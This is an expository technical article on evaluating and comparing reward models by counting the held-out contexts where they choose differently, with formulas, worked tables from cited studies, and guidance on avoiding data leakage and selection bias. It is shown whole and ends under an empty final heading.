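# Comparing reward models on the held-out examples where they disagree

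## Reward models and what their validation accuracy leaves out

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how good the response is in people's judgment or by some other standard. Developers build reward models because human judgment is slow and costly. Tens of thousands of human comparisons are enough to train a reward model, which can then rate any number of responses that no person has read. Most of those responses come from the policy, the language model that the developers want to improve.

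Teams usually choose between reward models by measuring their accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Two models can easily score within a point of each other, and even models with the same accuracy can be right about different prompts. The choice between them then determines which mistakes the policy learns from. Comparing the models on the held-out examples where they choose differently shows these differences, which overall accuracy hides.

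### From preference pairs to a score

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of collecting training data, in which labellers see a prompt and, most often, two responses, and mark the one they prefer. Each judgment becomes a triple of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists AI feedback and task verifiers (programs that check an answer) as alternatives to human labels, and the choice of source limits which distinctions the model can learn.

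A reward model starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or word fragment), with a linear layer that has a single output. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they usually take the reward from the output at the last token, once the network has processed the whole response.

Training needs some link between scores and preferences. The standard one comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

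P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the choices people made come out as probable, which means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

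over the training pairs. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected one leads. This is ordinary logistic regression, with differences in reward as the input.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score on a given prompt changes no probability, and the constant can differ between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to address this in *Helping or Herding* before combining scores across models, so they added a small penalty that pulls the summed reward of each pair towards zero. Without a fix like this, if one model gives a response 3.1 and another gives it 1.4, we can't tell which rates it more highly. But each model ranks the responses, so we should compare which response each one ranks first.

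The labels can also be unreliable. People judge under instructions and time pressure, the prompts can be ambiguous, and a labeller may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because reasonable annotators often disagree. A model that scores 70% on such a set may be close to the ceiling, but it still disagrees with the label on three pairs out of ten. Two models with that score could disagree with the labels on very different pairs.

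### Where the score goes

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution. Its KL divergence from the original policy (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16.

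Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, does change the weights. An optimiser looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

the expected reward less a charge for drifting away from where it began. A small λ makes drift cheap, and the policy then goes further in search of reward.

This problem has an exact solution. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where β takes the place of λ. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work through a prompt with only two possible responses, which the starting policy gives 90% and 10% of the time. With scores of 1 for the common response and 2 for the rare one, and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the rare response 23% of the time. If a second reward model swaps the scores, that falls to about 4%. So two reward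 models that disagree over one pair of responses can move the policy in opposite directions on that prompt, though whether the policy as a whole gets better or worse is a separate question.

### Data splits and headline accuracy

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) summarise the standard workflow in *Predicting is not Understanding*. A developer splits the data at random into a training set and a validation set, picks an architecture, and fits its parameters on the training set. The developer then refines the architecture and settings by trial and error, guided by results on the validation set. Eisenstein and colleagues, for instance, used the validation set to choose the best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from a training run. Validation accuracy therefore slightly overstates how well the model does on new data, because the developer chose the model partly for that accuracy.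 Test data are a third portion that the developer doesn't use to fit or choose the model.

Headline accuracy is the share of all contexts on which a reward model's choice matches the reference judgment. A context is a prompt, any conversation before it, and the candidate responses. The reference judgment is whatever counts as correct for that context, such as a human label or a verified answer. With two candidates, the model is correct if it gives the correct response the higher score, and random guessing would be correct half the time. Larger sets of candidates need a stricter rule. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across different preferences, uses both pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy, which counts a context as correct only if the model ranks the preferred response above every alternative.

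A small example shows what the number leaves out. Take ten test contexts with two responses each. Model A matches the reference judgment on contexts 1 to 8 and misses 9 and 10. Model B misses 1 and 2 and gets the rest. Model C misses 9 and 10, just as A does. All three have a headline accuracy of 80%. Yet A and C made the same choice ten times out of ten, while A and B chose differently on four contexts, with each of them right on two. Those four are discordant contexts for A and B, and the other six are concordant. (The words are only a description. No established method goes by that name.)

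Published results contain cases much like A and B. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and also scored each model on four older preference test sets. Two of the models in their ranking, one built on Llama 3 8B and the other on Mistral 7B, both average 74.3% on the older sets. They also score about the same on RewardBench's easier chat questions, at 96.9% and 97.8%. On the 456 harder ones, which include trick questions and responses that look good but answer a different prompt, the Llama model gets 76.8% and the Mistral model 50.7%, which is about what guessing would get. On reasoning, they get 97.3% and 73.9%. These gaps are not very surprising, since the two have different base models, but their averages on the older sets don't show them.

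### Underspecification

Developers can see when reward models have different base models. More surprisingly, models trained with the same recipe can score the same and still behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and nothing in the system favours one of them. If the pipeline distinguishes between models only by held-out performance, the model it returns depends on details that nobody thought important, such as the random seed, a number that determines things like the initial weights.

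Models can fail in use because their training data was misleading, which is the more familiar explanation. In one well-known case, a classifier of skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. If misleading data were the only cause, two models from the same recipe should fail in the same way, but D'Amour and colleagues found that they often don't. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then ran stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe a particular behaviour. Across computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical outcomes from health records, models with matching held-out accuracy got worse on these tests by different amounts and in different places.

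Teney and colleagues give an example in which the training photographs show cars in cities and birds in the countryside. One model could label them correctly from the shape of the object and another from the background, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Both models do equally well on validation photographs, because these come from the same source. A photograph of a bird in a street would distinguish them, because the model that relies on the background would label it a car.

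Underspecification is easy to confuse with two related terms, the Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as the models whose error on a dataset lies within a tolerance ε of a reference model's error. Predictive multiplicity means that models in this set can give conflicting predictions on individual cases. Teney and colleagues point out that both terms concern data from the same source as the training set, whereas their account of underspecification concerns behaviour on data from other sources. Reward models can exhibit both predictive multiplicity and underspecification. Two reward models exhibit predictive multiplicity when they disagree on a held-out preference pair. They may also agree on nearly all such pairs and disagree only on a new policy's responses, which no amount of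 validation data from the original source would reveal.

### The seed experiment of 2023

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the experiment that most directly measures the size of this effect in reward models. They used three sizes of T5, a family of Google language models that was already old at the time, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size they pretrained five models from scratch, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the preference data for each task, using a different seed each time. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, five from each pretraining run.

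Two of the tasks used human preference pairs, one for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and the other for helpfulness in dialogue. For a third task, factual consistency in news summaries, the reward models learned from labels on single examples.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on validation data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on the two preference tasks and 0.5 to 1.2 on the third task. The team then used the models for best-of-n selection among responses sampled from a policy, and counted how often two models picked the same response. Two models choosing at random would agree 50% of the time with two samples and about 6% of the time with sixteen.

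| Task | Parameters | Mean validation accuracy (± standard deviation) | Same pick from 2, different / same pretraining seed | Same pick from 16, different / same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220M | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 81% / 90% | 45% / 70% |
| TL;DR | 770M | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 78% / 89% | 39% / 65% |
| TL;DR | 3B | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 78% / 86% | 40% / 57% |
| Helpfulness | 220M | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 81% / 89% | 41% / 62% |
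| Helpfulness | 770M | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 81% / 87% | 41% / 58% |
| Helpfulness | 3B | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 81% / 86% | 44% / 55% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses about one time in five when there were two to choose from. When there were sixteen, they chose differently more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, though still far from always. Increasing model size did little to increase agreement. The largest TL;DR models were five or six points more accurate than the smallest but agreed with one another less.

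Some of these disagreements may be harmless, because sixteen samples from one policy may include several that are about equally good. The same experiment gives some evidence that not all of them were. On TL;DR with the 3-billion-parameter models, an average sample received a reward of 0.67. The best of 64 received 2.88 from the model that picked it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 from models with a different one. Part of the drop from 2.88 is expected, since a noisy reward model tends to overrate the sample it picks. That cannot explain the gap between 2.63 and 2.35, because neither group did the picking. The gap arose because models that shared a pretraining run with the picker also shared some of its errors.

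Averaging the scores of several models gives similar evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare best-of-64 summaries with samples from the unaided policy. Summaries picked by a single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised that to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. The larger model had learned from the same preference data, so it may have overrated all of them. A separate language model not trained on those data also ranked the single reward models last, by a clear margin on both tasks. If averaging helps, one side in at least some of the disagreements must have made a mistake that the other could correct.

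Reward models can also agree and be wrong. After RLHF on the helpfulness task, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both when it was trained on the average of five reward models and when it was trained on any one of three of them alone. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and preferred responses were lists no more often than rejected ones. Averaging could not correct this bias because the models shared it.

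RLHF also increased disagreement between the reward models. The team sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, most when λ was small and the two models came from different pretraining runs. This is the expected result of underspecification, because the policy was moving away from the kind of text on which the reward models had learned to agree.

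### Base models and released reward models

T5 is several generations behind current systems, and developers rarely have five pretraining runs to choose from, but they can choose a base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever. Models based on Llama favoured words of agency, like "freedom" and "success", while models based on Gemma favoured words of communion, like "love" and "friends". The effect was of medium size (a Cohen's d of about 0.4). It held when the team trained its own reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings, and they describe it as surprisingly durable under changes in the source and quantity of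 that data. One-word answers are very different from ordinary responses, so the result doesn't show how often two such models would disagree on a real prompt. It does suggest that the 2023 finding was not specific to T5, and that a reward model has preferences that did not come from its preference data.

Reward models can differ even when they share the same base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads in the same way on one frozen copy of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their scores still varied on the same prompts and responses. However, the paper measured the variance of the scores themselves, and some of that variance may not affect which response a model prefers, because Bradley–Terry training lets each model add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a given prompt.

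Wang and colleagues recently measured how often public reward models disagree, to learn why gains under one reward model carried over better to some reward models than to others. They had a Qwen3 model write ten responses to each of 300 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, they ranked the ten responses, which form 45 pairs, with three reward models. UltraRM-13B and a Skywork model based on Qwen ordered 40.3% of the pairs differently and agreed on the best response for just 19.7% of prompts. UltraRM-13B and a Skywork model based on Llama differed on 31.0% of pairs and agreed on the best response for 35.7% of prompts. Two models ranking at random would differ on 50% of pairs and agree on the best response for 10% of prompts.

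That is a lot of disagreement between models that developers might well treat as substitutes. But Wang and colleagues don't report accuracies alongside these figures, and the models were trained on different preference datasets, so some of the disagreement could arise because one model is better than another. The 300 prompts also had no reference judgments, so the counts don't show which model was right when two differed. The seed experiment compared models with similar accuracy, but it also lacked human judgments on the responses they disagreed about and used other reward models instead. This leaves open what disagreements between similarly accurate reward models show.

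## Finding the disagreements and counting who wins

Preference test sets already contain reference judgments, because nobody can compute headline accuracy without them. A developer with two reward models and a labelled test set therefore needs no new data to find out which model was right when they disagreed, only a different way of counting. For models A and B it goes like this:

1. Score every candidate response in every context with both models.
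2. Record each model's choice, meaning the response it scores highest.
3. Keep the contexts where the two choices differ. These are the discordant contexts, and their share of all n contexts is the discordance rate, d.
4. Compare both choices with the reference judgment on each discordant context.
5. Count the contexts that only A gets right (b) and those that only B gets right (c).

Step 2 ignores the size of the scores, so a model that slightly prefers a response counts the same as one that prefers it by five points. This loses some information, but it also removes the arbitrary constants in Bradley–Terry scores.

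Papers use several names for these quantities. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models on Yiddish, calls the items that exactly one model gets right "discordant pairs". *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) counts the "fixes" and "breaks" that a new method makes relative to an old one. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "swap rate", which is d. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses "maximum discrepancy" to refer to selecting the prompts and responses that best separate two reward models.

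Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, also measures how often two models disagree. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties the share they disagree on is d = (1 − τ)/2. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models rank a long list of things, people and concepts as answers to the question of what is the greatest ever. The average τ between two models was 0.55, so on average they ordered between a fifth and a quarter of the pairs differently.

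### The accuracy gap

Suppose every context has two responses, the reference judgment favours one of them, and neither model ever ties. Let a be the number of contexts that both models get right. Then

accuracy of A = (a + b)/n,

accuracy of B = (a + c)/n,

accuracy gap = (b − c)/n.

The a cancels, and the contexts that both models get wrong never enter. When two models choose differently between two responses, exactly one of them must be right, so b + c is the number of discordant contexts and d = (b + c)/n. Now let w be the discordant win share, b/(b + c), the fraction of discordant contexts on which A's choice matches the reference. B's share is 1 − w, so A leads by w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 on the discordant contexts, and

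accuracy gap = d(2w − 1).

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* compares two methods on 20 problems. Both methods solve 7, the new method alone solves 8, the old method alone solves 1, and neither solves the other 4. The new method's accuracy is therefore 15/20 and the old method's is 8/20, a gap of 35 percentage points. The methods disagree on d = 9/20 of the problems, and the new method wins w = 8/9 of those, so d(2w − 1) = 0.45 × 0.78 ≈ 0.35, which is the same gap.

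Contexts on which the models agree therefore cannot contribute to the gap, no matter how many there are or how hard they are. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) makes the same observation about its test pairs. If some of the evaluation contexts have no labels yet, labelling those on which the models disagree is enough to find the gap, but not either model's accuracy, because a stays unknown.

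Under the formula, very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same small gap. If A scores 71% and B scores 70% on 2,000 contexts, then b exceeds c by 20, and many pairs of values satisfy this.

| | Few disagreements, one-sided | Many disagreements, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,390 | 1,210 |
| Only A right (b) | 30 | 210 |
| Only B right (c) | 10 | 190 |
| Both wrong | 570 | 390 |
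| Discordance rate (d) | 2% | 20% |
| Discordant win share (w) | 75% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy gap | 1 point | 1 point |

In the first case, replacing B with A changes 40 choices, and 30 of the changes are improvements. In the second it changes 400 choices and makes 190 of them worse. A developer might be happy to make the first replacement without looking any further. Before making the second, it would be sensible to read some of the 190, since they could all be about medicine, or all be trivial. (A split of 30 to 10 is also hard to put down to luck, while 210 to 190 is easy to.)

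The two accuracies do little to narrow down d. If A scores 71% and B 70%, d can range from 1%, if B is never right where A is wrong, to 59%, if they never make a mistake on the same context. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 42% of contexts. In the seed experiment, reward models from different pretraining runs differed on about 20% of choices between two responses. Those responses were fresh samples from a policy rather than labelled test pairs, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that two runs of one recipe are likely to look more like the second column than the first.

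*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a small gap between two language models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday reasoning. The gap and the significance test result together imply that exactly one model was right on about 546 questions, split roughly 296 to 250. The leader therefore lost about five times as many questions to the other model as its net advantage of 46.

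### Why w needs d beside it

The discordant win share, w, makes a gap look larger than it is. "A wins 75% of the disagreements" sounds like a large lead, but in the first column of the table it amounts to a gap of 1 percentage point. With d = 40%, the same w would mean a gap of 20 points, so a reader needs both w and d to know the size of the gap.

Reporting w is still worthwhile because, unlike the gap, it doesn't depend on how many easy contexts the test set contains. If we add 2,000 contexts that both models get right to the example, the gap falls from one point to half a point, even though neither model has changed. The value of d also halves, but w stays at 75%. Because w leaves out these easy contexts, it can't show how often the difference between the models will come up.

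Publishing the counts themselves is safest, because readers can work out the rest from them. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini and reports all four counts (both correct, only Gemini correct, only GPT-4o mini correct, neither correct) alongside the difference in accuracy.

### Several responses, ties and grades

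When a prompt has more than two responses, two models can choose different ones and both be wrong. For example, in a set of 1,000 prompts with several responses each, one of them correct, only A might be right on 90 prompts and only B on 60, while on another 150 they pick different wrong responses. That makes 300 discordant contexts, so d = 30%. The accuracy gap is (90 − 60)/1,000, or 3 points.

Putting these numbers into d(2w − 1) gives nonsense. If w is A's share of all the discordant contexts, 90/300, the formula returns −12 points. If w is A's share of the contexts that one of them got right, 90/150, it returns 6. The formula assumed that B wins whatever A doesn't, and here that is false. The general version gives each model its own share:

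accuracy gap = d(w_A − w_B) = 0.30 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.03.

Some reference judgments also allow more than one correct response, as when two solutions to a problem are both valid. The models can then choose differently and both be right. Such contexts are discordant as the term is used here, because the choices differ, but not as *MameLoshnLM* uses it, because the models don't differ in correctness. The two definitions coincide only when there are two responses and exactly one is right.

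If a model gives its top two responses the same score, it is fair either to break the tie at random or to give the model half a point when one of the tied responses is correct. The two methods give the same result on average, but half points avoid the added noise. The gap is still the average difference in points between A and B. Software that takes the first of the tied responses is risky because many preference files list the preferred response first, so a model would get credit for every tie in those files.

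The reference can be tied too. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* acknowledges that the judge sometimes cannot say which response is better, and notes that such pairs contribute less to ranking the models, but its protocol still asks the judge to pick one. If the judge has no preference, a forced pick is close to random, and enough of these picks will pull w towards 50%. Recording a tie and giving both models equal credit avoids this, provided the context stays in n.

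Labels with grades need only a small change. Kotawala defines a paired difference for each prompt, the score of one model's result minus the score of the other's, and averages it over all prompts. For reward models, the score is the quality of the chosen response. The difference is zero whenever they choose the same response, so

quality gap = d × (mean quality difference on discordant contexts).

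The earlier formula is the special case in which the difference is always +1 or −1. Grades can reverse the result when one model is usually slightly better but sometimes much worse, because a right-or-wrong count ignores the size of each difference. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 discordant contexts by half a point on a ten-point scale and loses the other 40 by two points. Then w is 60%, but the mean difference is (60 × 0.5 − 40 × 2)/100, or −0.5, so B is the better selector.

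Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a graded comparison of this kind in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They train two simple scorers on the same responses from a small Llama model, one to predict each response's reward and the other to predict differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. On 200 held-out prompts, they measure each scorer's regret, which is the reward of the best response minus the reward of the one the scorer picks. Because the best response is the same for both scorers, the difference between their regrets is the quality gap between their picks. With 512 labelled responses for each training prompt, the scorer trained on differences had 9.7%, 13.0% or 24.0% lower average regret than the other, depending on which of three public reward models supplied the rewards. Those reward models also defined quality, so lower regret means closer agreement with them and not necessarily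 with people.

### Counts from a study of taste

Spangher and colleagues publish enough counts to check the formula on real data. To study how much of people's taste can be put into words, they collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and humour, along with everyday decisions people had made about those texts, such as which papers to cite or which answer to accept.

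They then trained two kinds of model to predict the decisions. The articulated model scores a text on a list of written criteria and combines the scores. A program checks some of the criteria, and a language model judges the others. The full model is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the texts and the decisions, so it can pick up on qualities that no criterion describes. It can also take the criterion scores as input. Both models give each text a number, as a reward model would.

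The items in the comparison were held out. Spangher and colleagues split the data 80/10/10 into training, evaluation and test sets, keeping texts with the same context, such as answers to one question, in the same set. They used only the training and evaluation sets to find criteria, and they say the test set stayed unseen until they scored the trained models. The articulated model's score for each item came from a version fitted without that item.

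Their main measure is "selection regret". Each model picks its top-ranked text from each group of competing texts, and the regret is the full model's hit rate minus the articulated model's. This equals (b − c)/n with the full model as A, so a positive number means that the full model chose better. Lee and colleagues define regret differently, as the shortfall from the best possible choice.

Three of the tasks concern scientific papers, which don't come in natural groups, so Spangher and colleagues paired successful papers with unsuccessful ones and counted how often each model preferred the successful one. Each context has two responses, so the simple formula should hold. The values of d, w and the gap in the table follow from the published counts.

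| Task | Pairs | Only full model right | Only articulated model right | d | w | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 56,901 | 12,565 | 2,852 | 27.1% | 81.5% | 17.1 points |
| Acceptance | 383,426 | 80,645 | 38,878 | 31.2% | 67.5% | 10.9 points |
| Spotlight selection | 460,148 | 118,958 | 89,239 | 45.2% | 57.1% | 6.5 points |

The gaps match the published regrets of .171, .109 and .065. Because the formula is an identity, this match confirms only that ties played no part. The order of the rows is more informative, since the models disagree most about which papers conferences pick for a spotlight, where the gap is smallest, and least about citations, where the full model wins more than four out of five disagreements.

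The pair counts make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because about 240 papers on each side are enough to make 57,000 pairs, with each paper appearing in hundreds of them. The 95% interval for the citation gap runs from 12.5 to 21.6 points. The share of pairs ranked correctly is the same as the AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. On these three tasks, the regret therefore just repeats the difference in AUC and adds no information about picking the best of a group.

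The other 13 tasks do involve picking from a group, and six of them show how much the pattern varies.

| Task | Groups | Picks differ (d) | Hit rate, full / articulated | Only full / only articulated right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers, mathematics | 992 | 45% | 56.8% / 50.1% | 218 / 152 | +6.7 points |
| Upvoted stories | 523 | 46% | 72.8% / 66.7% | 101 / 69 | +6.1 points |
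| Votes on mathematics answers | 1,140 | 37% | 65.0% / 60.9% | 230 / 183 | +4.1 points |
| Competition mathematics solutions | 310 | 73% | 80.0% / 79.7% | 36 / 35 | +0.3 points |
| Merged code changes | 202 | 89% | 91.1% / 91.1% | 13 / 13 | 0 |
| Cartoon captions, crowd vote | 64 | 97% | 50.0% / 75.0% | 9 / 25 | −25.0 points |

The competition solutions come closest to the situation that reward-model developers face. The two models are indistinguishable by hit rate, yet they pick different solutions in almost three groups out of four. In most of those groups, both picks were right or both were wrong, so the hit rate was unaffected. In the extreme case of the merged code changes, the models picked differently in about 180 groups, but only 26 of those had one right pick and one wrong one. A high d means little on its own when most of the options are good. Project maintainers had merged most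 of these candidates, so a random pick would have been right 81% of the time, and nearly all the remaining disagreements were between two accepted changes.

The gap favours the full model in 13 of the 16 tasks, is zero in two and favours the articulated model in one. The 95% interval excludes zero in only six of the 13. Some of the other gaps come from very little data. For example, the 12.5-point gap on a hashtag joke game comes from eight groups, of which the full model won two and the articulated model won one. The evidence that the full model selects better is good for papers, stories and mathematics answers, and weak elsewhere.

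Spangher and colleagues also weakened the articulated model by removing criteria and refitting it. On the stories, removing the 32 least predictive criteria lowered its AUC only from .665 to .662, but its deficit in hit rate grew from 6.1 to 9.6 points, or by about 18 of the 523 groups. Some of that growth may be noise, since refitting alone can move the deficit by about a point, and the same removal made little difference on the two tasks about mathematics answers. Even so, the story result shows that an overall measure can barely change while the top choices get worse.

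The negative result comes from the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which people write captions for a cartoon. The articulated model picked a crowd favourite in 75% of groups and the full model in 50%, which is what random picking would achieve. The interval for the difference, from −42.2 to −9.4 points, excludes zero. Spangher and colleagues leave the caption tasks out of their main figures because neither model can see the cartoon. That is a fair reason to doubt that the task measures taste in captions, but it doesn't explain why one model did so much better, since both had the same handicap. On a second caption task, predicting which entries became finalists, the full model won nine groups to six. They say in the main text that people preferred the full model's pick more often than not in every task where the two models differed. The crowd vote on captions contradicts that, and the merged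 code changes are a draw.

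## Keeping the evaluation data untouched

The formula for the accuracy gap is an identity, so it holds on any labelled data, including pairs that one of the models saw in training. But those pairs are a poor guide to which model will choose better on new prompts. Judging that requires untouched evaluation data, meaning contexts that nobody used to train, tune or select either model, or to design the comparison.

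### How data stops being untouched

Training on an evaluation pair is the most obvious way to spoil it. A model usually gets its training pairs right, so if only one of the two models trained on a pair, it has an unfair advantage there. If both did, they will usually agree on it, and d will be too low.

Test data can leak into training by accident when a developer splits the data by pair. A prompt with four ranked responses yields six pairs. If each pair goes to the test set with probability 20%, the chance that a given test pair has at least one other pair from the same prompt in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Some of those training pairs may even imply the answer, since a model that learns to rank response 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 will probably also rank 1 above 3. Splitting by prompt prevents this, as long as near-copies of a prompt go into the same set.

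Public benchmarks leak less visibly, because developers assemble preference datasets from older datasets. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) documents a case in its own training data. RewardBench took some prompts from the LLMBar test set, which contains prompts derived from Alpaca, a widely used training set. As a result, the first version of Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs contained 5,402 contaminated prompts, and 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts shared a run of more than seven words with the training data. The cleaned version still had 445 contaminated prompts and matched 460 RewardBench prompts.

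The Skywork team retrained its models on the cleaned data with the same settings, and their RewardBench scores went up, so leakage doesn't explain why the originals scored well. A shared run of words can also be a stock phrase rather than a leak. But a one-point gap on RewardBench amounts to about 30 contexts, and 460 possible leaks are more than enough to produce one. Overlap can also pass from one model to another through training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that a 70-billion-parameter model from INF Tech, which scored 95.0 on RewardBench, was trained on data derived from the cleaned Skywork set. It therefore shares whatever overlap remains with the Skywork model trained on that set.

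Examples used for tuning are also no longer held out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops written guidance for language models that judge responses. It uses 100 cases from each of five subsets of RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, as development data and tests on the other 1,263. That split is proper for the paper's own purpose, but anyone who later evaluates the resulting judge on the whole benchmark will include the 500 development cases.

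### The best of twenty checkpoints

Choosing a model by its score does less damage than training on the labels, but it is easier to overlook. Suppose a developer measures 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on the same 1,000 contexts. Each measurement has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 72.7%. The extra 2.7 points are due to luck and will not carry over to new contexts.

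Real checkpoints' scores share much of their random variation. An unusually easy test set raises all 20 scores together, and a checkpoint can get ahead of another only on contexts where the two disagree. If every two checkpoints disagree on a fraction d of the contexts, the winner's excess is roughly 2.7 × √(d/0.42) points, where 0.42 is the disagreement rate for independent errors at this accuracy.

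Even similar checkpoints are not safe to compare on the data used to pick the winner. Suppose the developer compares the winner with another model that is equally good, was not among the 20, and disagrees with them at the same rate. The winner's true discordant win share is 50%, but its share measured on the same 1,000 contexts will be higher.

| Discordance rate (d) | Winner's accuracy too high by | Winner's apparent win share (w) |
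|---|---|---|
| 42% (independent errors) | 2.7 points | 53% |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 55% |
| 5% | 0.9 points | 59% |

As d falls, the error in accuracy shrinks but the error in w grows. A chance lead of nine contexts is small out of 1,000 but looks like a clear win out of 50 disagreements.

Similarity between models helps explain why some test sets have lasted. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for almost a decade. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Accounting for this similarity roughly quadrupled the number of models that their statistical guarantee allowed on the same test set. The similarity also fits an earlier finding that when researchers built a new ImageNet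 test set, scores fell, but the models that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one.

### Selecting contexts with and without the labels

Picking out the discordant contexts is also a form of selection, but it is harmless because it uses only the two models' scores, so a developer can do it before anyone has seen a label. The same is true of any rule based only on prompts, responses and scores, such as keeping only medical prompts or only disagreements where each model gives the two responses very different scores. Such a rule changes which contexts the result describes, but it can't exploit chance patterns in the labels.

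Selecting examples by which model wins on them exploits chance variation. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, disagree on 400 contexts, which fall into ten categories of 40. By chance alone, A's best category will show a win share of about 62%. If the developer chose that category because A did well in it, the 62% is no evidence that A is better there. Trying several score thresholds and keeping the one with the largest win share has the same effect.

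Removing contexts with doubtful labels can bias the comparison. If a developer checks only the contexts that A lost and drops the doubtful ones, w rises even if the labels on A's wins are just as doubtful. It is fairer to apply the same check to wins and losses, ideally without knowing which model chose which response. Sealing the label file isn't enough if the person who sets the rules has already read the disagreements with the models' names attached, because that is an informal kind of labelling.

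### A protocol

A comparison that avoids these problems can go as follows.

1. Split the data by prompt, keeping all responses to a prompt, and any near-copies of it, together. Check the evaluation prompts for overlap with the training data of both models, including the datasets from which those data came.
2. Freeze the two candidates, including the exact checkpoints and the format in which they receive prompts. If there were more than two to begin with, choose between them on other data.
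3. Write down the comparison: what counts as correct, how to treat ties, which contexts to exclude, which categories to report, and which result is the main one.
4. Fit any score scaling on separate data. A plain comparison of choices needs none, but a rule that uses the size of a score difference usually does.
5. Score the evaluation contexts, list the disagreements and record d.
6. Open the labels once, count b and c, and report everything that step 3 promised.

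Developers will often notice something in the results they hadn't planned to look for, such as a run of losses on legal questions. They should report it as an idea to test on new contexts.

### What reuse costs

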